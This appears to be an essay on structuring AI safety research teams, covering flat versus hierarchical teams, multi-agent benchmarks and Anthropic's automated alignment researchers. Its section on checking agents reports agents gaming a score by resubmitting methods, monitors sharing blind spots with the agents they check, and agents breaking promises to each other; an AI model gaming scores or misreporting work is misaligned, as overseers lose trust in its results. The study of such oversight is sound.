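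Hiring everyone at once avoids one problem Brooks describes, newcomers interrupting veterans' work, because the team has no veterans. But it makes the problem of trust worse, since few members have seen each other work. The founders paid 50 applicants about $200 each to write a research proposal in four hours. Draganov thinks this test and references would have been enough to judge research ability, but the team was too new for the founders to claim that its culture had succeeded.

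### Flat and hierarchical teams

Dividing a team into smaller groups gives more people a say in the research only if the new groups have new leaders. *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) measures how flat a team is by its L-ratio, the number of people in leading roles divided by the size of the team. Leaders direct and present the research, while supporting members collect data, analyse it and discuss the work. A twelve-author paper with one leader has an L-ratio of 0.08. If the same twelve people write three four-author papers with one leader each, each paper has a ratio of 0.25, but so does a single twelve-author paper with three leaders.

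They identified these roles from what 89,575 researchers reported doing, then predicted L-ratios for about 16.4 million papers. Hierarchical teams' work was less novel than flat teams' and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers had more citations in the short term but less influence in the long term. Hierarchy also raised the productivity of people at the top and lowered it for those below. The published version of *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* reports that the same person was much more likely to produce disruptive work in a flat team than in a hierarchical team of the same size.

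Holding the person and the team size constant rules out two alternative explanations, but the type of project could still account for the result. A well-understood problem may need one director and several assistants, while an uncertain one gives more people a reason to direct. The predicted roles matched the reported ones only moderately (correlation 0.66), and the claims about disruption depend on a measure that researchers still dispute. The study also covers co-authors, who may not be permanent colleagues.

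Xu's *Flat Structure Is Better for Team Performance* reaches a similar conclusion from 7.7 million teams, using the length of members' careers as a proxy for power. This proxy is cruder, since the most senior author may have little to do with daily decisions.

The definition of a leader matters for teams that separate research leads from people managers. *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of 150,817 papers that state what each author did, distinguishes intellectual leadership from shared managerial leadership and cautions that the two may affect innovation differently. If one member of a four-person group directs the research and another manages the group, its L-ratio could be 0.25 or 0.5, depending on whether one or both count as leaders. If both count, adding a manager might make a team look flatter without giving anyone else a say in what it studies.

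### The case for one large team

Anthropic makes the opposite case, for working as one team, in the same advertisement that describes its interpretability sub-teams. It believes that the AI research with the most impact will be "big science", and says it works "as a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts" in preference to smaller, more specific puzzles. The statement concerns the whole company and was meant to attract applicants, so it isn't evidence that large teams work better. It does suggest that a federation of small groups may be bad at assigning most of its people to one expensive project.

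The two descriptions are compatible if sub-teams handle daily decisions while the company shares a few goals. Anthropic says it holds frequent research discussions so that people pursue the most important work. In the model, a weekly one-hour meeting for all twelve people would reduce the three groups' output from 9.9 to 9.6. That small loss is worth accepting if the meeting prevents some duplicated work, although each person would have only five minutes to speak.

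In the post from Google DeepMind, Shah argues for "roofshots", fairly obvious pieces of safety work that mainly require good execution, over attempts at a breakthrough. He expects a steady series of roofshots to achieve more in total, and sooner, than one very ambitious project. Small groups can pursue many roofshots at once, so his strategy gives them more to do than one based on a few large efforts.

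Shah also notes that Google DeepMind and Anthropic published similar numbers of papers on AGI safety in 2023 and 2024, although he thought Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team. That would make his own team at Google DeepMind more productive per person. He calls this a "very dumb" baseline, and it leaves out unpublished work. We can't conclude from it that temporary project groups are better than sub-teams, because the two companies differ in many other ways.

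### When dividing a team should help

Groups save the most time when they agree on an interface, meaning what each will supply to the others, and then leave it alone for months. Anthropic's hidden-objective audit had such an interface. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours an example of a bad one. Switching on a "be ethical" concept inside Gemini would take very little computation, but engineers would have to change code that many other teams use, and each of those teams would have to check whether the change affected them. As with the difficulty Shah described to Wiblin, dividing people into smaller groups doesn't help, because they still share one model.

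The groups' questions should also be separable, so that each group can interpret its own results without waiting for another's. In the model, each extra pair of people who need to talk across groups reduces output by 0.1. If all 45 remaining pairs need to talk, output falls back to 5.4. A team in the exploratory stage often can't predict which pairs will need to. It may do better to keep a new question within one small group until its members know which parts depend on each other, and then divide the work.

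Finally, each group needs a lead who can settle most of its decisions. If only one person on a team of twelve can judge whether an experiment is worth running, all three groups will wait for that person. Some people who could lead well may not know it yet. Nanda joined Google DeepMind as an individual researcher. Within months the interpretability team's lead stepped down, and Nanda took over without knowing whether he would be good at it.

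A team can test a new lead without dividing completely. If four of the twelve people form a group, the other eight stay together, and only the two leads talk across groups, output rises from 5.4 to 8.5. That is about two-thirds of the gain from forming three groups, and it requires only one new lead. If the trial fails, only four people have to change teams.

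## Do AI agents reduce coordination costs or move them?

A team can also grow without hiring by giving its researchers AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor. Agents don't need career planning, but someone has to specify their tasks, review their results and decide how far to trust them.

The evidence includes controlled experiments, because researchers can give the same task to one agent and then to several, and repeat this hundreds of times. But most of these experiments use software, puzzles or office tasks. The main results on alignment research are self-reported and come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

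### Twice the code and twice the load on reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025.

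Not all of this was due to the tools. When He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company, they estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The gain grew from about 12% when a developer started using the tools to a doubling after roughly nine months, so the tools have their own ramp-up, even for people who already know the code. The study didn't measure whether AI shortens the ramp-up of a new colleague.

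Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

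For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had 310. By these shares, the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers grew. Each reviewer did about as much careful reviewing as before, and most of the extra pull requests got a silent approval or no human review.

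The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain, would not show up in that figure. The same measure would be an even weaker check on alignment research, where an experiment can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing.

### When several agents do better than one

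Brooks's argument implies that extra workers help when a task divides cleanly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests something close to this by comparing single agents with four kinds of agent team on six sets of tasks. The table gives the range across the four kinds of team.

| Task | Change in success rate with a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
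| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one step to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. Kim and colleagues rated the two kinds of task as almost equally complex, so complexity alone doesn't explain why teams did so well on the financial tasks and so badly in Minecraft.

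Kim's group considered the software tasks divisible, yet teams of agents did slightly worse on them, so divisibility doesn't explain everything either. The group's explanation is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because the remaining room for improvement is too small to offset the coordination overhead. Most of the statistical patterns are tentative because the study used only six sets of tasks.

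The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some smaller or older ones, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models succeed more often alone, which would make teams less useful under the 45% rule, but they may also work together better.

A team of agents may also outperform a single agent because it does more work. Kim's group gave teams and single agents the same average budget for reasoning, but *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the group described no strict limit on each attempt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this problem. In one of them, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated their answers were right 71.5% of the time. A simple majority vote among five agents that never communicated was right 74.7% of the time and used less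 computation than the debate, so the debate's advantage over a single attempt is not evidence that discussion helped.

Across the audited studies, teams of agents scored about four percentage points lower on average than single-agent methods that could make several attempts or had the same budget as the team. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that one agent did at least as well as a team when both had the same number of reasoning tokens.

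*PACE* also includes a proof that helps explain this. If every agent starts with the same information and nothing new comes in from outside, their messages can't add any. The messages can only prompt the agents to think more about the information they already have. Unlike a human recruit, a second copy of the same model with the same instructions brings no knowledge or hunches that the team lacks.

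### Agents that share a codebase

Agents also have trouble dividing work that overlaps. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same program. The features were compatible but usually affected the same code. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent writing both features. The agents could message each other throughout, which reduced clashing edits but didn't raise the success rate, because messages were often vague or late and agents didn't always do what they had promised.

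Sub-teams of people save the most time when they agree on what each will supply. To test whether clear specifications also remedy coordination problems between AI agents, *The Specification Gap* (2026) split code between two agents and varied how much detail they received. Splitting the work lowered the success rate by 25 to 39 percentage points, and the loss was at least 25 points even with the fullest specifications, which named the data structures to use.

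Coordination overhead can also grow quickly with the number of agents. Kim's group fitted a formula to its results in which going from five agents to ten triples the number of reasoning steps. The number of possible links between agents rises even faster. Most of the data came from teams of four or fewer, so the estimate for ten is an extrapolation.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, built web applications with one to 32 agents and found that tokens per agent were lowest at about eight. The total kept rising as they added agents, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. This part of the study didn't measure the quality of the applications, so it doesn't show that eight is the best team size. It also used only one model.

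Changing how agents share information can reduce coordination overhead. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), requiring eight agents to share information through files reduced their output by about 42% on work that otherwise needed many messages. The same rule increased overhead on work that passed from one agent to the next. When agents organised themselves, their communication pattern followed the task, which is more like the reverse of Conway's law.

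A safety team has a further problem if each researcher has their own agents. *Worse Together* (Lampinen, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested five frontier models in situations where each agent worked for a different person but all of them shared a resource, such as a computing budget or a calendar. The groups got worse results than a single agent acting for everybody, even when the agents could talk to each other. Appointing a lead agent helped in some settings, as did requiring agents to read their messages before committing to anything. Ten researchers who each run several agents on the same computers may therefore need rules that they wouldn't need without the agents.

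### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The most direct evidence on alignment work comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built agents with Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, the agents had up to 48 hours to find training methods that improved several safety benchmarks without noticeably harming general ability. For all ten, the top-ranked method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

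Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic says its agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

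Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the test of general ability, though a second attempt might have changed that. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. Researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas with more time and resources.

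The agents divided the work in a way that avoided several kinds of coordination overhead that human teams face. Four "librarian" agents first surveyed the literature, and then five research agents worked on the failure in parallel. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and posted its code and score on a shared forum. Each round was a new session that kept only a file of notes from the last, so the agents had to get up to speed every time, but this took up nobody else's time.

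The agents closed 23.3% of the sycophancy gap with the forum and 17.1% without it. In a separate comparison, they closed 29.4% with the literature survey and 20.7% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be chance. If the differences are real, communication helped here because each agent had run experiments that the others hadn't, unlike agents debating a question they have all read.

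But the agents didn't explore very widely. Of the methods they tried for sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach. Starting from human ideas didn't improve their scores, and Chen's group suggests that current agents may not need research guidance from experienced people. That conclusion covers only part of the guidance a research lead gives. People had already chosen the failures, validated the benchmarks and written the rules, so the agents began with an unusually clear definition of success.

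Anthropic reported a similar result earlier in the year. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents working on how to supervise models more capable than their supervisors. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the agents outperformed human researchers.

### Who checks the agents

In Chen's study, much of the checking was automatic. Before seeing any results, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it couldn't change later. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data, another compared the code with the paper, and a separate program scored the trained model. A later search found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, usually an agent resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from these cases.

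The monitor that approved the code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have shared blind spots with the agents it was checking. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a reason to worry about this. In that study, 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. About 82% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct, but three AI reviewers together found only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel made. The AI reviewers also repeated each other far more than human reviewers did, so adding a fourth would probably help less than adding a person.

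*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that agents could leave a team falsely confident even if they have no wish to sabotage the research. Agents may make systematic errors in judgements that are hard to check, such as what an experiment implies about a more capable model. If neither people nor other agents notice these errors, the team will believe it has solved a problem that it hasn't. Chen's benchmarks avoid this difficulty because they only cover failures that people already know how to measure.

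The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about alignment research that resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects more trouble with conceptual work, which people often evaluate mainly by thinking about it, and where experts already disagree about which research is good. He also argues that agents could keep working while people review their results, with people stepping in only when they find a problem. This would save a lot of waiting, but it wouldn't help with errors that nobody notices.

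### A small team with agents

How much a researcher gains from agents depends on how long each result takes to check. In a hypothetical example, a researcher works 40 hours a week and needs 20 hours to do an experiment by hand. With agents, the researcher spends one hour specifying each experiment, plus the time needed to check the result.

| Hours to check a result | Results per week |
|---|---|
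| 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 4 |
| 19 | 2 |

If checking an agent's experiment takes four hours, the researcher gets four times as much done as by hand. At that rate, eight agents that each finish one experiment a week would keep the researcher fully occupied, and a ninth would only add to the queue of unchecked experiments. If checking takes 19 hours, the agents save the researcher no time. Cheaper agents don't change this. Chen's agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that trained the models, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

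A reliable automatic score raises the limit, because people then need to check only the best results. Chen's group could therefore use about 150 methods for each failure. A team without such a score must either read everything or accept results that nobody has read carefully, as the software company increasingly did.

In the invented model of a growing team, five people produce 4.0 units of useful output and eight produce 5.2. If agents multiplied each person's output by 1.5, as He's group estimated for code, five people would produce 6.0, more than eight people without agents. But if reviewing each other's extra work also doubled the time each link takes, the five would produce only 4.5, which is still more than five people without agents but less than eight.
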